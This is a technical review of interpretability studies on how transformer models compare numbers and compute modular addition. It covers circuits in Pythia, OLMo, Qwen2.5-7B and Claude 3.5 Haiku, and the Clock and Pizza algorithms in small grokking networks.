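Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two studies compared different things. Tigges and colleagues asked whether the same kinds of component appear in models of different sizes from one family, all trained on the same text. Xu asked whether heads with a certain attention pattern are equally important in models from different families. Both answers could be right, since OLMo could have induction and successor heads, as Pythia does, without depending on the five heads that Xu chose.

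The studies overlap on Pythia 1B, where their results are less consistent. Tigges and colleagues hold that induction heads support the year-span task, but when Xu removed Pythia 1B's induction heads as a group, accuracy fell by less than 1 point. One of the five start-year heads, 7.0, is a strong induction head, so it belongs to that group. The loss of 68.6 points must therefore come from the other four, or from removing several heads at once. Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, 4.4, is not among the five. It counts as an induction head because of its behavior on artificial repeated sequences, and it apparently attends elsewhere when the prompt is about years.

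Redundancy between heads can also make an ablation misleading. Xu's own results for Pythia 1B on the task with John and Mary are a clear example. Removing five name-mover heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. These effects add up to a loss of 26 points, but removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer John on average. The name-mover heads therefore matter a great deal once the other group is gone. Tigges and colleagues had measured direct effects on the logits and found that heads of this type are responsible for much of the last step.

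The same problem could explain OLMo's result for years. Xu removed five heads from every model, but OLMo 1B has 256 heads and Pythia 1B has only 128. If ten or fifteen heads in OLMo share the role of carrying the start year, removing five would weaken the model's preference for later years without changing its top answer. Tigges and colleagues observed this kind of sharing in larger Pythia models. Removing progressively more of OLMo's start-year heads would test whether accuracy eventually collapses.

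Xu's accuracy measure also can't distinguish a model that compares years from one that always picks a late year. No start year in his prompts ends in a number above 88, so a model that always answered 95 would score 100%. If ablation removed OLMo's information about the start year and the model defaulted to late years, its accuracy might hardly change. A fixed preference for late years would also produce a positive logit margin. Without a measure like the cutoff sharpness from the GPT-2 study, it is unclear whether the ablated model still compares the years or just favors late ones.

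Xu stresses that choosing heads by where they attend is also risky. On the task about people and cities, the five heads his method picked in Pythia 1B hurt performance, and removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Most of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, a pattern that has little to do with the content and appears in 54% of all heads in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo. When Xu excluded such heads, he found a useful set in Pythia but not in OLMo, where some of the excluded heads helped with the task. He recommends removing heads one at a time to find out which help.

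The largest gap is that Xu ablated attention heads but not the MLPs, where GPT-2 small makes the comparison. The three models could therefore compare years in the same way or in different ways, regardless of how similar the heads that deliver the year are. Xu acknowledges that he doesn't measure what information the heads carry or why the models differ. Tigges and colleagues found circuits that can include MLPs, but their analysis of roles covers only heads.

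### What would count as the same circuit

Trott (2025) points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that it is unclear what it means for two models to have the "same circuit". Requiring the same heads is too strict, because head 5.9 in Pythia-160m has no counterpart in OLMo, and even retraining the same model can produce different heads. In an experiment Xu cites from his earlier work, six training runs of one 51-million-parameter model produced different induction heads.

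Even within a single trained model, circuits with different connections may implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit they found in Pythia on the inputs used to find the others, and the circuits worked about as well there. To check that this test could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and their method then found circuits that differed in function as well as in structure. Researchers can't apply this test directly across models, because connections from Pythia don't exist in OLMo.

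Requiring only that two models use the same kinds of head is too loose a standard, as the move from 5.9 to 11.0 shows. It would be more useful to require that both models go through the same steps, each confirmed by an intervention. For the year-span task, the GPT-2 study suggests two steps to test: heads bring the start year to the last position, and MLPs there make later years more likely. Xu's ablations give fairly strong evidence that Pythia 1B depends on heads that attend to the start year, and the smaller margins in OLMo and OLMoE suggest that such heads contribute there too.

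Researchers could repeat the 01 test from the GPT-2 study on each model's MLPs and see whether the model begins to favour years that are too early. OLMoE would need extra care because its layers can send different tokens through different experts, so different MLPs may handle 1732 and 1785.

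## Comparing two quantities in Qwen2.5-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku

The year-span prompt contains only one of the two numbers being compared, and GPT-2 supplies the other as its answer. Other prompts give both numbers and ask which is larger. Hindupur and colleagues studied such prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba trained to follow instructions, and traced the computation down to individual MLP neurons. They found that the model compares the numbers' positions along straight lines, even though the vectors for the numbers also form a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that does seem to need curves. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this comparison when deciding whether to start a new line of text.

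### Changing which number Qwen picks

Each prompt in the Qwen study begins with an example of the answer format, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and ends with a question such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". Qwen answered all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers correctly.

The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts, a source and a target. For example, the source prompt might ask about 99 and 61 and the target prompt about 12 and 61. They then copied part of one internal vector from the source run into the target run, a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention.

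A patch that does nothing leaves the answer at 61, while one that carries the larger number itself should change it to 99. When a patch worked, the model output 12, the smaller number in the target prompt. The patch had made the first number count as the larger one, and the model then output whatever number was in that position. So Qwen seems to work out the position of the larger number and then retrieve the number there.

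Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the model's most likely next token is the one the patch should produce, which in this example is the 1 in 12. The first digit is enough to identify the number because the numbers in each pair of prompts all start with different digits.

Some patches changed part of the number as well as the position. For example, the researchers took the whole layer-13 vector at the 0 in "55 and 70" and put it at the final 3 in "55 and 33". Qwen answered 30, probably because it copied the 3 from the unpatched first digit and the 0 from the patched position. Such mixed answers were common. This patch scored 98% on the first digit but only 11.5% on the whole number.

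### One direction for each number

Hindupur and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of a vector that could change the answer. A patch along a single direction has the form

x′ = x + ((x_source − x) · u) u

Here x is the vector in the target run, x_source is the vector at the same place in the source run, and u is a unit vector. The formula replaces x's coordinate along u with that of x_source and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

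The researchers found u with distributed alignment search, which starts with an arbitrary direction and gradually adjusts it, much as a language model is trained, until swapping the coordinate along it changes the answer as often as possible. They fitted the direction on 128 pairs of prompts and tested it on 400 others. An earlier attempt with only 16 pairs scored 100% on those pairs but 68.8% on new ones, so the method can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample.

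Swapping one coordinate out of 3,584 at the position of the first number, after layer 13, changed the answer as predicted in 94% of trials. The coordinate rises with the size of the number, and the researchers describe this rise with a logarithmic curve. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 40 and 80.

The one straight direction was enough to control the answer, while the direction of greatest variation had little effect. The same vectors lie on a bent curve when plotted along two of the directions in which they vary most, but this doesn't by itself show that Qwen calculates with the curve. Swapping the entire vector at this place worked in only 7.2% of trials, perhaps because this also overwrites information that the model needs later to copy the number.

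The result was somewhat weaker for three-digit numbers. Two separate searches found directions with accuracies of 86% and 80%.

### From two numbers to one flag

Because attention only looks backwards, the comparison has to happen at the second number or later. In layer 14, head 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies its size. The copy arrives along a new direction, v₁. The second number already lies along another direction, v₂, so the vector now contains the sum

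x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers and f₁ and f₂ are their coordinates. The two directions are almost at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them is −0.08), so the numbers hardly interfere with each other. Together the two directions span a plane in which every pair of numbers has its own place. A straight boundary separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. When the researchers set the two coordinates by hand to a grid of 9 × 9 values, the model's answers changed roughly along this boundary.

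The table gives the interchange intervention accuracies, depending on which number differed between the two prompts.

| What the patch replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| At the first number: its direction, after layer 13 | 94% | not tested |
| At the second number: whole vector, after layer 13 | 0% | 98% |
| At the second number: v₂, after layer 13 | 0% | 79% |
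| At the second number: v₁, before the layer-14 MLP | 71% | not tested |
| At the second number: the plane of v₁ and v₂, before the layer-14 MLP | 81% | 94.8% |
| At the second number: whole vector, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| At the second number: flag direction, after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The second row shows that information about the first number reaches the second number's position at layer 14. When only the first number differs, patching that position after layer 13 never changes the answer, but patching it one layer later succeeds in more than four out of five trials. Patching only the plane at layer 14 works nearly as well as patching the whole vector, so little else in that vector seems to matter for the choice.

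Head 14 is probably not the only component that delivers the first number. Swapping v₁ in this head's output alone worked in 46% of trials, while swapping it in the residual stream, which also includes other heads' contributions, worked in 71%.

The MLPs of layers 14 and 15 convert the position in the plane into an answer. Each MLP neuron in Qwen computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a gate that is close to zero for negative values, and multiplies the results. A neuron can therefore be inactive over most of the plane and respond in one region. In layer 14, neuron 9459 is active only for a limited range of numbers, and within that range it responds to whether the second number is larger. Neuron 6150 only marks a region, without comparing the numbers. In principle the model could skip this MLP step, because a straight line through the plane already separates the two answers.

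Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. For all two-digit numbers, each of the most important ones responds positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it is not. They write their result along one direction of the residual stream, and the coordinate along it is a flag with two values, one for each possible answer. The researchers found this direction from prompts in which the first number differed. It worked every time on new prompts of that kind, but in only 65.5% of trials when the second number differed, so a single direction may not fully capture the flag.

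As in GPT-2 small, several neurons work together to make the comparison. To find them, Hindupur and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs and took the top 20 for each of the two kinds of prompt pair. Twelve neurons were on both lists, six in each layer. Patching the plane lost much of its effect when the researchers held these 12 neurons at their original values.

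### Three numbers

With three numbers, such as 47, 82 and 63, Qwen repeats the procedure at each number after the first, computing a flag for whether that number is the largest so far. At 82 the flag is on, because 82 is larger than 47. At 63, two heads in layer 14 bring in the first two numbers, the three coordinates add up as before, and the flag is off. A head in layer 20 then attends from the end of the prompt to the largest number and copies that number's position to the end.

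How this head finds the right number is still unknown. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may check the flags from last to first and take the first one that is on. This rule would give 82 here and would also work for 47, 63 and 82, where the flags at 63 and 82 are both on.

The evidence for three numbers is weaker. Patches rarely changed the model's top answer when the first or second number differed, so the researchers instead measured how far the patches moved the logits toward the predicted answer.

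### What the Qwen tests leave out

The numbers within each test differed by more than 10 and had different first digits, so the tests included no pairs such as 56 and 57. Qwen compares those correctly too, but the patching results don't show how. A model could compare 99 and 61 by approximate size and use something more precise, perhaps the digits themselves, for closer numbers.

Distributed alignment search can also find a shortcut, a direction that changes the answer without representing the quantity. This happened at the second number, where the direction it found partly encoded which number was larger, so the researchers used the direction of greatest variation as v₂ instead. The heads and neurons they identified make a shortcut less likely elsewhere, because nobody fitted these parts of the model to the task.

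Finally, the directions are sufficient to change the answer but may not be necessary, and neither may the 12 neurons. Holding the neurons fixed shows that the patch's effect passes through them, but it doesn't show that Qwen would fail without them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited length, and a model continuing such text has to predict where each line ends. In one of the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues studied, lines have at most 50 characters. The last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long and leaves room for eight more. The next word should be "aluminum", but it needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model has to break the line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

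Predicting where a line of wrapped text will break is hard for a language model because its input tokens don't come with their lengths. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, estimate how much space remains and compare that with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks well from the third line on.

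The counting starts in the first layer. Each of several attention heads roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, an average of about four characters per token, and a correction for long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

The model's average vectors for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisted curve, somewhat like a helix, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Although the curve isn't straight, a linear readout after the second layer predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 out of 1. Ten features are each active for a stretch of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and two or three overlapping features together mark a place on the curve.

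Two tests show that Claude uses this six-dimensional space. Deleting it in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for a different count. The probability of a line break changed with the count they put in, even when they replaced only the six-dimensional part. The deletion is evidence that the model needs this information, and the Qwen study doesn't provide similar evidence for its directions.

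### Comparing by rotation

The vector at each line break contains the length of the line that ends there. An attention head computes one vector from the current position and another from an earlier position, and their dot product determines how much the head attends to the earlier token. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point in the same direction.

Placing the count and the width along straight lines would not work well, because their product would grow with each of them. A count of 45 would then give a larger product with a width of 100 than with a width of 50, although only the shorter line of text is nearly full.

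Curves solve this because different numbers point in different directions. Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, whose weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve. After the rotation, each count points in the same direction as a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. The same rotation works for lines of any width. It raises the cosine between the best-matching count and width vectors from about 0.25 to close to 1. The weights of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

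A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space. The first one the researchers examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads have rotations with different offsets, so their outputs change most at other distances from the end of the line. The summed outputs of three such heads distinguish all the relevant distances. Here too, the researchers could change the line-break prediction by substituting a different number of remaining characters.

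The last step again compares two quantities, the remaining space and the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, these quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average vectors and tested it on real text. Given one place with a line break and one without, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

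The researchers also used their explanation to find a way to make the model mispredict line breaks. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction more were mostly symbols from code.

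It remains unclear how Claude combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, and how it handles words made of several tokens. Claude's weights are not public, but *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping set-up with open models. It reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Lines or curves

The title of the Qwen study, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, is a reply to the Claude study's title, but the two results conflict less than the titles suggest. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.

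Claude's boundary heads must detect when two numbers are nearly equal, and they do this within the attention step, which can only multiply vectors. In Qwen, the attention head copies the first number whatever its value, and the MLPs then compare the two numbers. MLP neurons can apply a threshold to numbers represented along a straight line, so Qwen has less need for a curved representation.

Claude's task also requires more precision than Qwen's. An error of two or three characters can put a word on the wrong line, and Claude has to distinguish up to 150 character counts. If it represented them along a straight line, it would need either very long vectors for high counts or very small steps between neighbouring counts. The tests on Qwen used numbers from 10 to 99 that always differed by more than 10.

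Claude's last step is to determine which of two small numbers is larger. This is where its task is most like Qwen's, and the mechanisms are also most alike here. Claude places the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, adds them and separates the cases with a flat boundary. Qwen does nearly the same with y₁ and y₂. The evidence for this step is better in Qwen, where changing the two coordinates changed the answer. In Claude, the evidence is only that a flat boundary predicts line breaks well.

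Neither study rules out the other's explanation for the model it examined. Gurnee and colleagues replaced either the whole average vector or its six-dimensional part, so they don't show that replacing a single direction would have failed. Their argument against a straight line is good but mostly theoretical. Hindupur and colleagues would have missed an effect of the curve that matters only for close numbers. Testing Qwen on pairs such as 56 and 57, and patching a single direction in Claude, would help settle the question. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to quantities that have an order and don't repeat in cycles. They allow that addition may depend on more of the curve, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the number helix suggests.

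### Price limits and birth years

Flags like the one in Qwen had already turned up in Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that follows instructions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, told this model to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. They considered four methods that would always give the right answer:

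- check whether the price is above the lower limit, and leave the rest to a later step;
- check the price against each limit separately and combine the two results;
- measure how far the price is from the midpoint of the range;
- treat the range as a single unit and check whether the price falls inside it.

For each method, they searched for parts of Alpaca's vectors that behave like the method's intermediate results. Suppose the range is $2.00 to $6.00 and the price is $1.00. If part of the vector records whether the price is above the lower limit, then replacing it with "yes" from another prompt should change the final answer from no to yes. The first two methods passed such tests at least as often as Alpaca solves the task, which is 85% of the time. The last two peaked at about 72%, despite a higher baseline (60% instead of 50%). Alpaca therefore probably checks the limits one by one.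 The search had nearly 17 million adjustable parameters, so a high score alone would be weak evidence, but the gap between the methods is stronger evidence. These results cover only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because the model made too many errors on other ranges.

A model can compare numbers that do not appear in the prompt. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", which require it to recall two birth years. A linear method with five components predicted birth years, death years and the latitudes of places from the vectors at the names, with an R² above 0.8. They then shifted the vector at the second name along the first of these components. In roughly the first half of the layers, this changed many more answers than a shift in a random direction did. The results for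 birth years were similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The difference was small for latitude, but Llama answered only 56% of those questions correctly, so there was little to disrupt.

El-Shangiti and colleagues counted how often the answer changed, without checking whether it changed in the predicted direction. If the shift makes Messi seem younger, the model should say more often that Cristiano was born first. A count of all changes can't separate this effect from a general disruption of the model. The comparison with random directions partly addresses this, but Hindupur and colleagues' test is stricter because it requires one particular answer.

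### When models know more than they answer

A model can also encode the correct result of a comparison and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but when the notations differed they were right only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors, picked the larger number in 93.5 to 98.9% of cases.

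Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever the values. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that these two models superficially imitated the prompt's single worked example instead of comparing the numbers. The probe also had an advantage because only the probe had been trained on this task. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 94.8%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the models' lack of training in using the information. Yuchi and colleagues did not patch the vectors, so their results don't show whether the models use the information that the probes read.

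Units cause similar trouble. Asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a model has one cue that favours the first length, the larger number, and one that favours the second, the larger unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on lengths and weights. The correct answer depends on the sign of

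margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04, so the second length is slightly greater. The models were accurate when the margin was large and made many errors near zero, where the two brackets nearly cancel.

The researchers then tried to predict Qwen3-4B's preferences for metric lengths. The exact margin explained 69% of the variation in these preferences, while features that record only which number and which unit is larger, not by how much, explained 82%. For close comparisons, with a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, the exact margin explained 2% and the simpler features explained 76%. The model therefore relies heavily on crude cues in close comparisons and hardly at all on the exact difference.

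Sasaki and colleagues also used interchange interventions, and could control the model's answers better through the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units than through the full size of each quantity. This suggests that the model does not first convert both lengths to a common unit. The result is weaker evidence that the model uses crude rules, because the two differences add up to the exact margin, so a model that compared them precisely would always be right. The interventions replaced 512 dimensions for each difference, whereas Hindupur and colleagues needed only one for each number.

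## Modular addition in small transformers trained only on that task

The most detailed account of how a transformer adds comes from studies of small networks trained only on modular addition. Given two numbers a and b, the network learns to output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way, with a modulus of 12. Eight hours after 9 o'clock is 5 o'clock, because 9 + 8 is 17, and 17 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 5.

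### Grokking

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Both numbers range from 0 to 112. The transformer has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each prompt consists of a, b and an equals sign, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible prompts. The training set contained 30% of these prompts, and the test set contained the rest.

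The network soon answered every training prompt correctly but still did badly on the test prompts. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training prompts). Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also in small transformers, and *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that it later appeared in other kinds of network.

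The network had never seen the test prompts, so it can't have memorized their answers, a possibility that remained open for GPT-2's greater-than circuit.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on several circles and adds by rotating around them. On a circle of frequency k, an increase of 1 turns the angle by

w = 360 × k/113 degrees

so counting from 0 to 113 takes k full turns. On each circle, the network does the following:

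1. It looks up the coordinates of both numbers, which are cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. It computes the coordinates of their sum from the angle-addition identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It scores every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

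A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or any whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c is the correct answer. This is the full form of the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication.

With a modulus of 10 and a frequency of 1, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their coordinates are (−0.309, −0.951) and (0.309, −0.951), and the identities give (−1, 0) for the sum, which is at 180 degrees, the angle for 5. Adding the angles gives the same result, since 252 + 288 = 540, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The score is 1 for 5, about 0.81 for 4 and 6, and −1 for 0. The network needs no separate step for the wrap-around, because a full turn returns the point to the same position.

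Step 3 is easy for a transformer because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for any given c, so the network can store them in its output weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies each vector it copies by an attention weight that depends on the prompt. In this network, the attention from the equals sign to a was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two of the four heads seem to use this to form part of the products, while the other two only strengthen the number vectors. The MLP then completes the sum's coordinates.

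### Why the network needs several circles

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart. If the correct answer scores 1, the numbers on either side of it score 0.998, and a little noise could make one of them score highest. Changing the frequency doesn't widen the gap, because 113 is prime and so every frequency puts the numbers in the same 113 places in a different order.

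The change in order is useful, though, because the correct answer has different neighbours on each circle. At frequency 14, its neighbours are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it. At frequency 35, those numbers are nearly on the opposite side. Nanda and colleagues use this example to explain why the network adds up the scores from several circles:

| Frequency | Correct answer | Answer 8 too high | Answer 16 too high |
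|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 3 | −0.410 | 1.305 |

(Their paper gives −0.56 for the last cosine, but it works out to −0.651.) The network itself used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks that started from different random weights each used three or four frequencies, which varied between networks.

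### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The researchers found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the vectors the network looks up for the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those six.

The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits have almost the form that step 3 requires. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, approximate these weights with a remainder of under 0.55% of their size. The neurons' activity along these directions closely matches the coordinates of the sum, and a single wave in a + b explains between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction.

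Most individual neurons also follow the pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula with waves of one frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the correct answer gets less probability:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
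| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activity | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so this one does worse than guessing when the ten directions are removed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably. The evidence therefore covers both sufficiency and necessity, which is true of few studies of language models. It is strongest for the last part of the algorithm, from the neurons to the logits. It is less certain how the neurons come to hold products of waves, and later papers dispute the explanation.

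### What changes before the jump

After working out the trained network's algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies from the logits and measured how much worse the network did on its training prompts. For the first 1,400 epochs, the removal made little difference, so the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies, but its test loss stayed high. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorized solution faded and the test loss suddenly fell. The network had therefore begun to build the circuit well before its test accuracy jumped.

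Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the model's weights during training. Memorizing thousands of answers takes larger weights than rotating around a few circles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar explanation, in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

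Networks trained on 60% or more of the prompts generalized immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Networks trained on the original 30% without weight decay did not grok, although some did with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. In one network, they fixed all attention weights at the same value. The heads could then add the vectors for a and b but not multiply them, which should make the Clock algorithm much harder to learn. The network still learned modular addition.

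It also placed the numbers on circles, but it worked with the midpoint between them. The midpoint's coordinates are the averages of the two cosines and the two sines, and by a standard identity they equal

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

With a modulus of 10, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is at 270 degrees, and the midpoint between 2 and 3 is at 90 degrees. Both pairs have the answer 5, and the midpoint of every pair with that answer lies on the same line through the centre. Each other answer has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm.

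The network must treat the two ends of a line as the same answer. Doubling the angle does this, because 90 degrees becomes 180 and 270 becomes 540, which is the same place. The doubling requires only absolute values, since for any angle t

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The neurons in these networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons can produce an absolute value, one for the positive inputs and one for the negative. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. The network then compares the result with each candidate c as before, so the final scores are

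Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 10, 0 + 5 and 1 + 6 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The network compensates by also using circles on which the same numbers are not opposite each other.

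### Telling Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues developed two tests from these formulas. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. It does in the Pizza algorithm, because the network uses only the average of the two vectors. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. Distance irrelevance is low if the logit depends mainly on the difference, as in the Pizza formula.

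They also reduced the number vectors to their three strongest circles and measured how many answers remained correct:

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle, the network with constant attention failed for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

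Reporting only one of these percentages can be misleading. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the waves of one algorithm explain 81% of the variation in artificial data generated from the other. The networks it trained with a modulus of 31 had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, which places them closer to the Clock algorithm.

To see what makes a network use one algorithm or the other, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention:

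attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

The networks mostly used the Pizza algorithm at low values of α and the Clock algorithm above a threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network helps the MLP more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks seem to use the Clock algorithm on some circles and the Pizza algorithm on others.

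Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had clearly circular number vectors, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the vectors formed a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later work. Nanda and colleagues had found some version of the Clock algorithm in every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized, but they didn't vary the attention in this way.

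### One algorithm or two

These results became a test of the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions. If small changes to a tiny network change the algorithm it learns, researchers can't expect much similarity between the algorithms that large networks learn.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but the neurons can do something similar. Each active neuron narrows the answer to a group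 of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it to other groups, and the correct answer is the number that all the groups share.

The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in transformers and in networks without attention. The simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers, are an exception because they use every possible frequency. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the other networks use so few.

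This account unifies the Clock and Pizza algorithms at a fairly abstract level. It explains why networks use several circles, but a network could follow the same plan with either algorithm's steps. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the steps are also the same. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type, and examined the input to the MLP neurons of one frequency. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in this input lay in two dimensions, and the inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

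Part of this disagreement comes from measuring neurons at different points. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the neurons' activity after ReLU. McCracken and colleagues found that the input to ReLU in the first layer was close to a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Both findings can be right, because applying ReLU to a sum can create products, much as squaring x + y creates the term 2xy. In that case, the MLP does much of the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues partly attributed to attention.

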